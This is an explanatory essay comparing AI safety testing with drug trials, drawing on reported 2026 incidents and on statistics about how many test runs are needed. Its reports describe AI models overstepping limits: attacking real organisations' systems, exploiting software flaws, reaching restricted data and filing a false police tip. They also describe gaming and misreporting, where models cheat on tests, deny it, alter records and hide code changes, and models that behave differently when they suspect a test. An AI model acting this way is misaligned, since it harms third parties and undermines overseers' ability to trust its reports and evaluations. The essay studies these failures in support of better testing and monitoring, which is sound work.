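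More runs do not solve this problem. A million runs without a failure would put a very low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for situations that the model classifies as tests. Similarly, if a drug caused clots only in people who were not enrolled in a trial, no trial of any size or length could reveal the danger.

One partial check is to compare how often a model mentions testing in evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam. In most of the safety tests, Beam mentioned testing about as often as in ordinary use, which suggests that those tests did not look especially artificial. The exception was a set of tests in which users tried to talk the model out of its safety rules. Beam's developers pointed out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

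Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

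Järviniemi and colleagues recommended treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. A model that behaves badly because it thinks a situation is unreal can make the same mistake outside a test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

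Developers record almost everything their models do in tests, but several incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for months because nobody had looked at the right records. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in the second week of October. They then found that the tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and had never reached them.

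The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

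A more serious incident took longer to find. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

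The delay with rofecoxib had a different cause, because the evidence that the drug was worse than placebo did not exist until large trials had run long enough for the heart attacks to occur. The record of the January incident existed from the day it happened, so better searches could shorten delays like that one considerably.

These incidents also show that tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic responded to the October cases by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer, but it may make them less like real use and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

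### What testers can do with software

The best argument for short tests is that testers can copy a model as many times as they like. A thousand copies can each work for 30 hours at the same time, so the test is over in 30 hours, whereas APPROVe took more than four years from the first enrolment to the last result. Testers can also give every copy the same starting point and change one sentence for half of them, which gives a cleaner comparison than any trial in people.

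Short tests do find failures. When the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs of the test that led to the July incident. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

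Investigators can also return to the moment before a failure and run the model again from there. No doctor can do this with a patient. Anthropic used the method to study its September incidents, and the reruns changed its view of each model:

- Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited the transcript to make this less plausible, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
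- Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so its good behaviour in the original incident may have been luck.

Even a complete record does not fully explain a model's behaviour. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have relied on it so heavily. It also examined the model's training and found no single cause there.

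Repeating a test on newer models is also quick. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is probably real, but its size outside the test is uncertain because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

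### Why 1,000 runs may count for far fewer

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs of the same model in the same situation are not independent. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs of one exercise all attacked the same company, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence about how the model behaves across exercises. Similarly, if a model passes one exercise 1,000 times, testers learn a lot about how it handles that exercise but little about how it would handle others.

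A standard formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per situation − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the results are within one situation, from 0 (no more alike than results from different situations) to 1 (always the same). Suppose 1,000 clean runs consist of 50 runs in each of 20 situations:

| Correlation within a situation | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
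|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so testers learn more from new situations than from repetitions. This similarity also makes failures more dangerous after release, because millions of people use the same model. A patient vulnerable to rofecoxib may be unusual, but a common situation that makes one copy of a model fail will probably make the others fail too.

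Even a wide range of tests may leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the September incidents. The company explained that it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

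A model may also do well on an old test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic made substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but in later case studies set in simulated workplaces, models altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. The rofecoxib trials had a similar limitation, because the participants were healthier than many of the people who later took the drug. That difference was easier to describe because researchers already knew which conditions raise the risk of a heart attack, while nobody has a comparable list for AI systems.

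Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguished severe misbehaviour that would appear across many situations from the kind that depends on context. The report judged it very unlikely that the company's models had an undiscovered problem of the first kind. For context-dependent problems, it argued only that the expected harm was low, and it acknowledged that this could be wrong if such problems were harder to find and more harmful than expected, or if models recognised tests more often than the company believed. This difference in confidence is reasonable, because short tests are much better at ruling out failures that would show up almost anywhere than failures that appear only in certain contexts.

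### Monitoring AI systems like drugs

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes that AI evaluation borrow from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. It recommends continuous monitoring of AI systems in use, mainly because some harms to users, such as dependence and lost skills, build up over time. It also recommends that evaluators be financially independent of the companies they assess and rank findings by severity, so that one very serious incident would trigger action sooner than many minor ones.

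Pharmacovigilance worked poorly for rofecoxib, since doctors' voluntary reports revealed little about its heart risk. But an AI system attacking a company or filing a false police report is more like the liver failure caused by the imaginary drug, because even a single case is suspicious. Monitoring should therefore work better for an AI system's own misconduct than it did for rofecoxib.

It would have to rely more on the developers' records than on complaints from the people affected. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have reported the false tip because they never saw it.

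Requiring every AI model to complete a drug-style trial as long as APPROVe would delay release by years. Most of that time would add little evidence about failures that testers can provoke in an afternoon by changing a model's instructions or history. The longer trial also would not solve the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested, if they could still tell it from real use. Gradual release with close monitoring handles both problems better because it produces evidence from real use, but members of the public would be the first to encounter a failure.
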